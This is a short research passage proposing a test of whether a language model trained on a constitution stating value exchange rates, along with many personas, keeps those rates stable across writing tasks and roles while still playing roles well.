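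We don't yet know whether a model can keep its values while changing its manner. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy, Maiya and colleagues measured traits, and Lu and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt still changed prices after training. A direct test would train a model on a constitution that states some exchange rates, along with many personas, and then repeat the choices from Trhlik and colleagues' study in new writing tasks and roles. If the exchange rates varied no more than they do when researchers repeat the same question, and the model still played its roles as well as before, it would have stable values and a flexible manner. If the rates held steady only because every character had started to sound like the same assistant, training would have made the rates stable but the model worse at playing roles.
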